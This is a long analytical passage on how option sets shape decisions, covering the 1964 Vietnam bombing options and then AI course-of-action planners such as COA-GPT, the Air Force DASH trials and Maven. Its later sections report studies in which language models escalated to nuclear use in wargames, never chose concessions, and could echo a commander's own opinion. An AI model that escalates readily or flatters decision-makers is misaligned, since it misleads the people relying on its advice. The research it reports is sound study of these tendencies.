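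The fallback could have led to two different plans. Under one, the United States would have kept a low limit on its personnel in South Vietnam and built a stronger position elsewhere, perhaps in Thailand. Under the other, it would have bombed briefly and conspicuously as a last effort, publicised the South Vietnamese government's failings, and negotiated a neutral settlement when the bombing failed. According to *Military Pressures Against NVN*, nobody developed either plan, and outright withdrawal was rejected almost as soon as it was raised.

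The group's edits left the three options unchanged but removed the case for the fallback, which made every bombing plan look better, much as a bad fallback helps Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent. The principals went further on 24 November, when they agreed, over Ball's objection, that losing South Vietnam would be even more serious than the group had written.

### How the options converged

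By 8 November the group had toughened Option C. It now allowed attacks on targets unrelated to infiltration, and American negotiators would begin by insisting on the full official objective. Robert Johnson complained that C now differed little from Option B. He thought the main remaining differences were that under C the United States would say it was willing to negotiate and would be unwilling to carry the bombing through to the end. Ford expected Hanoi to confuse the two options. McNaughton wanted a slower pace and a longer wait before any peace conference, but the group accepted only the longer wait.

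Meanwhile Option B became harsher. On 14 November Mustin wrote, apparently puzzled, that the Joint Chiefs had not asked for operations "necessarily that inflexible" and that all their plans allowed the president to suspend the bombing. *Military Pressures Against NVN* suggests that the drafters may have wanted to keep B distinct from the tougher C, or to make B unattractive to the president, but the Pentagon's historians had no document that showed which.

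Option A also became more like the others. Its extended version began with armed flights over Laos and could lead to strikes on supply routes in North Vietnam, which made it militarily similar to the original Option C.

By the end of the month, Johnson's three options differed little on whether to bomb or whether to seek an early compromise. All three included some attacks on the North, and all three set terms for talks that Hanoi would almost certainly refuse. If B led to talks anyway, the group wanted American negotiators to take a position that the Communists were unlikely to accept, so that the conference would break up and the bombing could resume. The options still differed a good deal in the amount of force. The Joint Chiefs' plan, for example, began with the airfields near Hanoi, while C began with infiltration routes.

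The group compared the options by the likely reactions of other governments, the reactions within South Vietnam, and the chance of getting what it wanted from the Communists. It thought B had the best chance of achieving American objectives but also the highest risk of a major war with Hanoi and possibly China. C was in between, and the group preferred it as easier to control. (A chronology in the same volume of the Pentagon Papers has the group favouring B, but this is probably a mistake, since both the detailed narrative and the White House record of 19 November point to C.)

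The group was pessimistic about Option C. At best, it thought, Hanoi might pretend to comply and wait for another opportunity. In a middle case, Washington would find that nothing had improved in the South and would have to decide whether to risk war with China. The Pentagon's historians concluded that the group liked Option C more for its methods than for its likely results.

### What Johnson heard on 19 November

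Johnson heard about the options while the group was still revising them. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*, Rusk described the first as a negotiated settlement "on any basis obtainable", the second as a sharp increase in pressure, and the third as an "in between" course. Johnson asked to hear them again, and William Bundy listed A, B and C, but his first option was to carry on as before, with reprisals for major attacks.

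One official's summary of the options included the settlement, but the next official's left it out, and the note-taker recorded no comment on this. Rusk may have been careless, but his version would have given the president a much wider choice.

McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that the officials working on the problem were concentrating more and more on Option C, and would continue to do so unless Johnson told them otherwise. McNamara added that all the planners were leaning towards C, though work on B was well advanced. Bundy also said there had been no progress on the "devil's advocate" exercise, which was meant to produce a persuasive case for negotiation and withdrawal. Rusk and William Bundy answered that Ball had made some progress, though he had been busy with other assignments. Rusk promised that the staff would not let "irresistible momentum" build up behind any one option.

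It is therefore hard to argue that the staff hid the gap from Johnson, since he knew which option they favoured and that the case for withdrawal was behind schedule. He could have told Ball to work only on that case, but the memorandum records only that he asked for the military to take part before anyone made firm decisions, because he couldn't face congressional leaders otherwise.

### Objections from the CIA and the Joint Chiefs

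Two days later, Ford (1964) sent the director of the CIA a critique of Option C, *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers*. He thought the option would probably have an ambiguous result, and asked whether the United States would then keep moving to harsher attacks "in search of elusive victory". He also thought South Vietnam might collapse during the campaign. Even if the campaign worked, the South would still need to make considerable progress, perhaps with massive American help, to survive the next Communist attempt. He worried that Washington expected success "on the cheap", and wanted it to look harder at a "beefed-up" Option A.

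In a covering note, Ford and three senior colleagues called the group's papers generally sound and agreed that the United States needed new courses of action. Four colleagues helped Ford with his sharper critique, but he noted that they did not necessarily agree with all of it. The critique doesn't seem to have become the CIA's position, since McCone may have supported B when the principals met.

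The Joint Chiefs also objected to Option C, but from the opposite position. They wrote their own list of five alternatives. The first was to end the American commitment and withdraw as gracefully as possible. They didn't want to withdraw, but they thought this was implicit in the group's papers and should appear as a separate option. The other four were present policy; graduated pressure with no decision in advance on how far to go; graduated pressure with a commitment to see it through; and intense attacks from the start. They believed only the last two could succeed, and they rejected the group's Option B as a false account of their views.

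*Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013) uses notes of the Joint Chiefs' meetings to show how Wheeler explained the objection to graduated pressure (option C) by comparing the choice to poker. If Washington bombed hard at once (option B), Hanoi would have to bet "a stack of blue chips" or fold, but under C it could stay in the game for a few white ones. Taylor replied that the president could always move from C to B, but never from B to C. Wheeler answered that Hanoi might match each small step, so that the United States ended up carrying out B anyway without first having destroyed the airfields and fuel depots.

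Both arguments are reasonable, and both depended on how Hanoi would react, which nobody in Washington knew. Taylor was right that starting small keeps the choice open, but it also gives the enemy time to prepare.

The most basic challenge came from General Wallace Greene, the commandant of the Marine Corps. He had raised the possibility of withdrawal on 2 November because he didn't think the public was ready for war. On the 27th he told the other Chiefs that the government should first decide whether Vietnam was the place to make a stand. If it was, he favoured option B, but he said this would make it an American war, and if the public wouldn't support one, the United States might have to pull out. The other Chiefs did not take up the point. Greene wanted more bombing than almost anyone, yet his question was much the same as the one in William Bundy's deleted passage.

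### Ball's dissent and the two-phase plan

The principals discussed the group's work on 24 November without Johnson. Ball asked whether bombing the North would directly improve the situation in the South, and McNamara said it would not unless it reduced infiltration. Ball doubted that Option B or C would make the South Vietnamese government work better. He and Rusk thought that trying either and failing would do more harm to American prestige.

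Ball had been working on an alternative. In another paper from about this time, he suggested that if the South Vietnamese government was about to collapse, Britain could ask the Soviets to help arrange a small international conference to negotiate a compromise. The principals don't appear to have discussed this as a fourth option, and Ball did not push consistently for neutrality. Three days later he said that a neutral South Vietnam couldn't last unless someone first defeated the Viet Cong.

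The group's strongest point in favour of B was that it had the best chance of achieving American objectives, but all the principals except Wheeler doubted this. They disagreed about whether B was riskier, as McNamara thought, or less risky, as Wheeler did. Most preferred some form of C.

Taylor joined them on 27 November with a bleak report on the South and proposed an extended Option A plus the first stages of Option C. Over the next three days the principals turned this into a two-phase plan. In the first phase, lasting about thirty days, the United States would fly armed reconnaissance missions over Laos, support more South Vietnamese raids on the northern coast, and be ready to retaliate for major attacks. In the second, if the South Vietnamese government had improved and Hanoi had not yielded, the United States could begin bombing the North, gradually increasing the attacks over perhaps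 two to six months.

*Military Pressures Against NVN* describes how William Bundy's draft of this plan changed around 30 November. The revised draft left out the summary of the Joint Chiefs' alternative, in effect presenting Johnson with a united front. It also used softer wording so that he would not have to commit himself more than necessary.

Johnson met the principals on 1 December. The paper in front of him contained the two-phase plan instead of options A, B and C, but Wheeler presented the Joint Chiefs' alternative to him in person, calling for heavy strikes on airfields and fuel depots in the first three days. Wheeler later told the other Chiefs that nobody had disagreed with his paper "except to the course of action recommended". Wheeler was convinced that Johnson had made the decision with Rusk, McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and Vice President-elect Hubert Humphrey before the meeting.

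Johnson approved the first phase and accepted the second in principle. He wanted to strengthen South Vietnam's leadership first, and sent Taylor back to Saigon to tell the government that stronger action depended on its reforms.

### From the first phase to sustained bombing

The first phase made little impression, although graduated pressure depends on the enemy noticing each step and expecting a worse one. The flights over Laos began on 14 December, with two missions of four aircraft a week. The Defense Intelligence Agency later concluded that the Communists apparently hadn't distinguished them from the air strikes and escort flights already going on there. On 24 December the Viet Cong bombed an American officers' billet in Saigon and killed two people. The plan was meant to punish attacks like this, but Johnson's administration decided against a reprisal.

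The condition for the second phase wasn't met either. South Vietnam's generals purged the civilian government in December, agreed under American pressure to restore it, and overthrew it again in late January. By then William Bundy, McNaughton and Taylor thought the United States should go ahead whatever the South Vietnamese did. Bundy saw only "some faint hope" that bombing would improve the situation. He thought its main benefit would be putting the United States in a stronger position to defend Thailand.

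In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked American installations at Pleiku and Qui Nhon. Johnson retaliated against the North, and in March he began Operation Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign that he escalated slowly, with pauses in the hope that Hanoi would negotiate. Poole and Andrade judge that the campaign did little to discourage Hanoi. They argue that graduated pressure had worked in the Cuban missile crisis because the Soviet Union knew it was outmatched at every level of fighting, while North Vietnam believed it held many of the advantages. Poole and Andrade write for the Joint Chiefs' history office, but they don't claim that the Chiefs' plan would have worked.

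### Three explanations

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts give one explanation in *The Irony of Vietnam*. In a passage that The National Interest quotes, they describe Vietnam policy papers as "loaded with false options", with humiliating defeat and total war on either side of the choice that officials wanted. Such a middle option could placate both hawks and doves. This explanation fits the meeting of 19 November quite well. Rusk introduced C as the course "in between", and the harsher version of B could have made C look more moderate to a president subject to the compromise effect.

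But both outer options, A and B, had real supporters. The Joint Chiefs wanted something close to B and argued for it until the day of the decision. Ford wanted more work on A, and Taylor built his proposal on it. Supporters of C had favoured graduated pressure since earlier in the year, so its middle position was not why they liked it. In the end Johnson approved a weaker plan that the principals had put together from A and C, rather than C itself.

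The Pentagon history *Military Pressures Against NVN* argues instead that officials compromised until they reached a "lowest-common-denominator" proposal, which left Johnson no real choice among viable options. This better explains the two-phase plan. Taylor wanted air strikes to raise South Vietnamese morale, civilian officials wanted to squeeze Hanoi slowly, and the military wanted to destroy the North's ability to support the war. They disagreed about the purpose of bombing, but most of them could support a small first step. Allison's bureaucratic-politics model would predict much the same.

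Johnson had no developed plan for doing less, but the claim that he had no real choice goes too far, because on 1 December he could have accepted Wheeler's plan for a much heavier attack. The historians are partly right that officials had run out of alternatives to military pressure, but the officials had helped cause the shortage. They had left the fallback plans undeveloped and the case for withdrawal to a man who had other duties.

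Third, the staff may have tried to give Johnson what it thought he wanted. The historians thought the working group was probably getting some guidance from the White House, and McGeorge Bundy was well placed to tell the principals about the president's mood. This would explain why the principals diluted the plan just before Johnson saw it, but it explains less well why they all accepted bombing in some form. Most senior officials had already agreed in September that the United States would probably have to attack the North at some point. And if Johnson did ask for Ball's paper in October, he wanted to read at least one argument for a settlement.

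These explanations may all be partly right. The middle-option account fits mid-November best, compromise fits the last week, and anticipation fits the final edits. The surviving documents can't establish how much each contributed. The Pentagon's historians did not have the White House files, so they reconstructed the decision of 1 December largely from handwritten notes and later instructions. Wheeler thought Johnson had really decided before the meeting, but he wasn't there when Johnson supposedly did so. According to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7*, its editors could not find William Bundy's first draft of the summary paper, dated 17 November. Even that draft might not show whether anyone made B harsher on purpose.

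The documents also cannot show what Johnson would have done with a serious plan for withdrawal or a neutral settlement. He probably would have rejected one in December. In September he had asked his advisers whether anyone doubted that Vietnam was worth the effort, and Taylor, Wheeler, McCone and Rusk had all supported staying. Such a plan might have had a better chance in late January, when South Vietnam's government had fallen again and William Bundy saw only a faint hope that bombing would help. By then, however, the plans ready for use were for bombing.

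## How AI planners build sets of options

William Bundy's working group spent most of November 1964 writing three options for Vietnam, and software can now draft that many in under a minute. An AI planner is a system that drafts, scores or ranks courses of action. Most new ones use a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, called the prompt.

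When a staff uses an AI planner, people still have to decide what counts as a fact, how many casualties are acceptable and which options the commander sees. They often make these decisions when they write the prompt or the scoring formula, perhaps months before the mission is assigned.

### Inside COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes one of the best-documented AI planners, a program from the US Army's research laboratory. The program sends a commander's mission to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, or to a related model that can also read a map image, and returns courses of action within seconds.

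They tested it on a river crossing in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The 16 friendly units had to cross from west to east by several bridges, destroy the 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The game's software controlled the enemy units, which took up fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range.

The prompt describes the model as an assistant to military commanders and lists six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. It also gives the mission, the four bridges and the position of every unit on both sides, which is better intelligence than any real staff has. The model must then order each friendly unit either to move to a point and attack anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit.

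Each unit follows its command until the battle ends, and neither command includes a time. The model therefore can't plan a feint at one bridge followed an hour later by the real crossing at another. The researchers needed simple commands that the game could carry out, but their short list ruled out many ordinary plans.

The prompt also covers screening, with a template in which the model must explain why each option is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. The same model therefore writes each option and argues that it passes, and the template has no field for saying that an option fails. The remaining test, completeness, is reduced to checking that every friendly unit has a command, which is much easier to pass than a test of whether the option covers the operation from start to finish.

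COA-GPT can generate several options at once, but in the experiment the researchers asked for one at a time, so the program produced each option without others to distinguish it from. They collected five options from each version of the program and simulated each option ten times.

### Approval before the test

The reviewer sees a map with blue arrows for movements and red arrows for attacks, a name such as "Operation Multiple Bridges", and a short description of the strategy. He can ask for changes in plain English. The program simulates the plan only after he approves the final version, whereas in the Army's process the wargame comes before the commander's choice.

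To compare the plans fairly, Goecks and Waytowich wrote the human feedback in advance. In the first round, they told the program to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. In the second, they told it to send only the scout unit to one of the bridges and to send everything else except the aviation against the enemy artillery in two groups. Together, these instructions gave every unit a task. The scores improved with feedback, but by then the plan was close to a directed course of action, and the program was only filling in the details.

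The simulation gives 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat back over a bridge. A plan that gets 12 units across, destroys 10 and loses 8 scores 120 + 100 − 80 = 140. A more careful plan that gets 10 across, destroys 6 and loses 2 also scores 140 (100 + 60 − 20). The formula values one friendly unit the same as one enemy unit, a trade-off that a general would expect to judge for himself. The researchers list no points for seizing the objective.

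On this score, COA-GPT did better on average than earlier AI methods, and its best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert. But it lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest, plausibly, that this is because the expert could give new orders throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave orders only at the start. A commander who saw only the total score would think COA-GPT and the expert had done almost equally well.

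COA-GPT has since gained new features but is still an experiment. In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Leaders can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map, according to the laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). A general can draw an arrow to the downstream bend, which is more precise than typing "cross where they are weak".

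Researchers can also swap the program's components without rebuilding it. This helps research, but it means a headquarters could get different options for the same mission after a software update. The laboratory still plans to study how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs.

### Software that compares the options

Other designs also leave the comparison to software. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose automating every stage of planning, but they report no test of the whole system. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency.

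In one design, a language model extracts the tasks and purpose from the higher headquarters' order. Other programs analyse the terrain and estimate where unseen enemy units are. The system then generates friendly options, simulates them against the enemy's most likely course of action, and recommends one based on its chance of success, expected damage and reliability.

Park and colleagues claim that current AI can "generate all possible CoA options" if it has good data on routes and forces. This seems too strong. Each of the river division's eight battalions could cross at the highway, the bend or the ferry landing, which gives 3⁸, or 6,561, possible assignments before considering timing or artillery. Even if the software could list every plan, it would have to discard nearly all of them.

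Testing only against the most likely enemy plan also falls short of American practice, in which the staff considers the most dangerous plan as well. Park and colleagues suggest that the same model could generate both sides' plans if it learned enemy doctrine. But without a separate player for the enemy, such as a staff's intelligence officer, the model might leave out of the enemy's plan the counter-attack that its own plan fails to guard against.

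The proposed display is better because it would show the commander how the software derived each prediction and at which phase each option gained or lost an advantage. On the map of enemy forces, solid lines would mark observed units and dashed lines would mark the software's estimates.

Maathuis's *Multi-Agent System for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations* automates the scoring of finished options. Three software agents, acting as military, technical and legal advisers, compare six criteria in pairs, using phrases such as "more important". The system turns the phrases into ranges of numbers, averages them, and calculates weights and totals.

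In the test case, a coalition wants to stop a terrorist group that is using a cargo ship. It can cut the power to a port, temporarily disable the port's fuel pumps, or feed the ship false satellite navigation signals. The system scored these options 22.9, 41.8 and 35.3 per cent respectively, so it recommended disabling the pumps. The ranking stayed the same when Maathuis varied the judgements slightly.

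The percentages are shares of preference, so three equally good options would get 33.3 per cent each. A commander in a hurry could easily read 41.8 per cent as the chance of success. Averaging also lets high scores from two other advisers outweigh the legal adviser's objection. If a lawyer on a human staff says that cutting a port's power would be unlawful, the staff should drop the option.

### The Air Force's trials

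The US Air Force tested AI planners against people in a series of experiments called DASH, held in Las Vegas in 2025. For the second, DASH-2, seven teams had two weeks to build their tools. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Not all ten would have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

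These plans were much smaller than the river division's. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the task as finding the best available weapon system to destroy a target that someone had already identified. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the humans, which is compatible with Claude's account if the humans made mistakes too. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. That is encouraging for the engineers, but it also means that one fault in the code had made a fifth or more of the options invalid.

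DASH-3, later that year, used more complicated problems and included Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account of the results. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were valid.

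The gap is large, but the conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, explained how in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most of the operators had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and had about 20 pages to read beforehand. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so its software could use them.

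The comparison is also between the best tool's 97 per cent and the 48 per cent for the humans as a group. The simulation didn't fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2. Organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. One operator called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

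Still, staffs in war often have to plan in unfamiliar situations with too much to read and too little time. The result is reasonable evidence that software can produce workable plans for problems like these faster than people can. It is weaker evidence about a general's choice between *North* and *South*, where both plans would work and the general has to judge the value of each.

### Three options out of three hundred

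Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 options, so if he sees three, the software or its operator has already cut 99 per cent of them.

The river division's planners picked three ideas from perhaps a dozen, which allows 220 possible sets, while picking three from 300 allows about 4.5 million. The choice of which options to show was always important, but with 300 options it largely determines what the commander can decide.

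*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. But a commander usually gives his intent in a few sentences, which are not exact enough to produce a ranking. A programmer, an operator or the model has to set how many casualties are acceptable for the bridgehead before software can sort 300 crossings for the river division's general.

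The three highest-ranked options may also be nearly the same, as the top five were in the Finnish air-battle trial. At the river, the top three could all be *North* with the artillery in slightly different places. A designer can prevent this by requiring the options to differ, but must then decide how. If the options must use different crossing sites, *Ferry* may appear on the slide again.

Ranking can also place flawed options highest. Suppose 97 per cent of 300 options are valid and nine are not. If those nine ignore the time vehicles need to refuel, they will look faster than the valid plans, and a ranking that rewards speed may put three of them in front of the general.

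A long list of plans can also help the commander if he can search it. He could ask for the best plan at each crossing site, or the fastest one that loses fewer than a hundred soldiers. The staff would then have less control over which options he considers than it has with three slides, because he could find one nobody had recommended. If the screen shows only the top three plans, he has no more choice than he had with the slides.

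### What commands were using by late 2026

American headquarters now use AI for planning in their regular work as well as in experiments. There is much better public evidence that they use it to choose targets and weapons than that they use it to draft whole courses of action.

The tool closest to a staff's work is Thunderforge, which the company Scale AI is building for the US commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it is meant to draft operations plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, claims a 36 per cent cut in planning time and cites results from both commands. Because Scale AI sells the product, its claim is weak evidence even about speed.

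US Space Command used AI tools in November 2025 to help develop its campaign order for the following year. Four teams each approached the problem from a different point of view, such as Space Command supporting other commands or receiving their support, and switched to a different tool on the second day. Staff then checked the output, and an official called this approach "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). The team that treated Space Command as the one receiving support produced the most options, so how a team framed the question probably affected how many options it got.

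The most widely used system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. Officials said that more than 100,000 people had access by September 2026, twice as many as in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

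Maven proposes which aircraft or other weapon should attack each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). It also lets users weigh possible responses, and the Pentagon is extending it into modelling and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Using one system is simpler, although disagreement between two separate systems can sometimes reveal a mistake.

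Palantir has also demonstrated something much closer to a staff briefing, described in NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*. An analyst asks a chatbot what enemy unit has appeared, and it suggests it is an armoured battalion. The analyst then asks for courses of action, and the chatbot offers several for a commander to approve, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team. If the chatbot has misidentified the unit, every option may be designed for the wrong threat.

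The United States used AI in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed this in a video but named no system. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said the tools sift data in seconds and humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Neither statement shows that AI drafted the courses of action commanders chose from.

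There is weaker evidence that planners used AI for the American operation in Venezuela. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, writes that many observers report they did and that Cooper confirmed it officially, but Cooper's statement was about Iran. It is plausible that planners used AI for Venezuela, since Maven was already in use across the combatant commands, but it is unclear what they used it for.

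*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a forthcoming tool that uses software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own, and notes continuing concerns about who governs them. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts did this work during the Iran war at Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies.

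### Staffs that write the options by hand

Some officers who like these tools don't use them to develop courses of action. Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described their approach for the Modern War Institute after an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their plans officer built each concept at the map with the commander and the operations officer. He then talked through the plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed him, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order.

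The brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours. The captains argue that AI should reduce the staff's clerical work so that they have more time to think, and that it should never set the commander's intent or accept risk for him. They also had the software write awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

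They found errors in the output, including wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Their section chiefs caught the errors before the orders went out. At the river, a travel-time error of that size could be enough to screen out *South*.

AI can influence the options even when a staff develops the courses of action without it. The same brigade used AI to pull tasks and constraints out of the division's order and to draft parts of the mission analysis. People checked the results, but they might not have noticed anything the software left out.

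*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's staff college that compared 14 students working by hand with two students using AI agents. The larger group took about five hours and the pair took two. One agent summarised the order, another analysed the enemy, and a third combined their work and proposed the criteria for evaluating courses of action. The human planners would then have had criteria proposed by software before they had any courses of action to evaluate.

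The AI team's briefing left out some material, including risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced the gaps to the agents' instructions. To avoid bias, the students had used a different language model to write those instructions. The agent that assembled the slides didn't have the original scenario, so it couldn't restore anything the other agents had dropped. The experiment had only one team on each side, so it can't show how often this would happen, but it shows how an omission in a prompt can reach the commander's briefing.

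### Where the staff's judgements go

Many AI planners also use retrieval, in which software searches stored documents and adds the passages it selects to the prompt. The staff's old judgements end up in that step and several others:

| What the staff had to judge | Where the judgement goes | What it could change at the river |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts and constraints matter | Retrieval | An old report that the road bridge is down removes *Air* |
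| What the mission requires and which actions are possible | Prompt | A list of commands without times rules out a feint |
| Whether an option passes the screening criteria | Template in the prompt, or an automatic check | An hour's error in travel time removes *South* |
| How the enemy will react | Simulation | The enemy reserve arrives in four hours instead of two |
| How much each criterion counts | Scoring function | One enemy unit makes up for one of the general's own |
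| Which options the commander sees | Ranking | Three versions of *North* fill the screen |
| What to emphasise and recommend | Display | *North* appears first, with a percentage beside it |

On a human staff, the general can usually find the person who made a decision, such as the captain who sized the reserve, and ask why. The programmer who chose an AI planner's scoring function may work for a company in another state and know nothing about the area of operations. The operations officer may not know that anyone chose the scoring function.

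However, software makes it easier to test how a judgement affects the result. The general can't ask tired officers to forget the past 22 hours and plan again with casualties counting double, but he can run an AI planner again with a new formula. He would need several runs with each formula, because COA-GPT wrote different plans for the same mission, so a new result might be due to chance. An officer who wants *North* could therefore rerun the software until *North* ranks first. Unless the system keeps a record of every run, the general will see only the last one.

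## What AI-drafted options lean towards

An officer can steer the general by rerunning an AI planner until it ranks *North* first, but the software can also favour some kinds of option when everyone uses it honestly. For example, it may propose force too readily or repeat the general's own opinion back to him.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which language models chose from a list of actions that researchers had written. A model that writes its own list might behave differently, so these experiments are better evidence of which options a model tends to pick than of which it would draft.

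### Escalation in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented nations. All five escalated early in the game, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

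Over 21 games, Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 changed most with the scenario, reaching that level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when losing.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, criticises one of the game's rules. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe, and never with a milder one. These replacements happened 46 times and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions in both of those wars.

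The accidents inflate the figures for nuclear use, but they can't explain why no model made a concession. The lack of concessions matters more for planning, because an AI planner with the same tendency might draft three options for using force and none for a settlement, much as William Bundy's group left its fallback plans undeveloped in 1964.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes much of this to the models' training. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that their threats will be believed. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation. This kind of explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it because developers don't disclose their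 training data.

Other studies found much more restraint. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models given geopolitical scenarios in English chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 valid decisions. Those scenarios were worded in terms of diplomacy and border disputes, while Payne's models faced an opponent they had to beat.

The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country each model was advising, and repeated every version five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model sometimes recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, though nearly all of these recommendations were for threats.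 The share of such answers ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The average was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't establish whether 8 or 23 per cent is too high.

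The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asked only once might not suspect that another run could contradict the first.

### The language of the prompt

Even the language a model works in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation on the last move of a game. Its opponent had no nuclear weapons, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win, and left out civilians and ethics. These are the launch rates for four of the models, with 30 runs in each case:

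| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Already winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason. In scenarios where the model was already winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. American and Japanese officers planning together could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same facts.

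The prompt was deliberately amoral, while a real staff would mention the law and the people living near the target. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a real strike. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the prompt's language, so translating it isn't a dependable safeguard.

In these studies, whether a language model is too aggressive or too cautious depends on the model, the wording, the deadline and the country it advises, so they don't show a general bias either way. This variation makes the bias hard to correct for. The general could allow for his staff's extra half hour of shelling because he knew about it, but he probably doesn't know whether the current version of the software is too aggressive or too cautious about river crossings.

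### Different models, similar answers

If three companies' models learned from much the same manuals and histories, their agreement on a plan is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent advisers. A headquarters that asks all three for a plan might still treat their answers as separate opinions.

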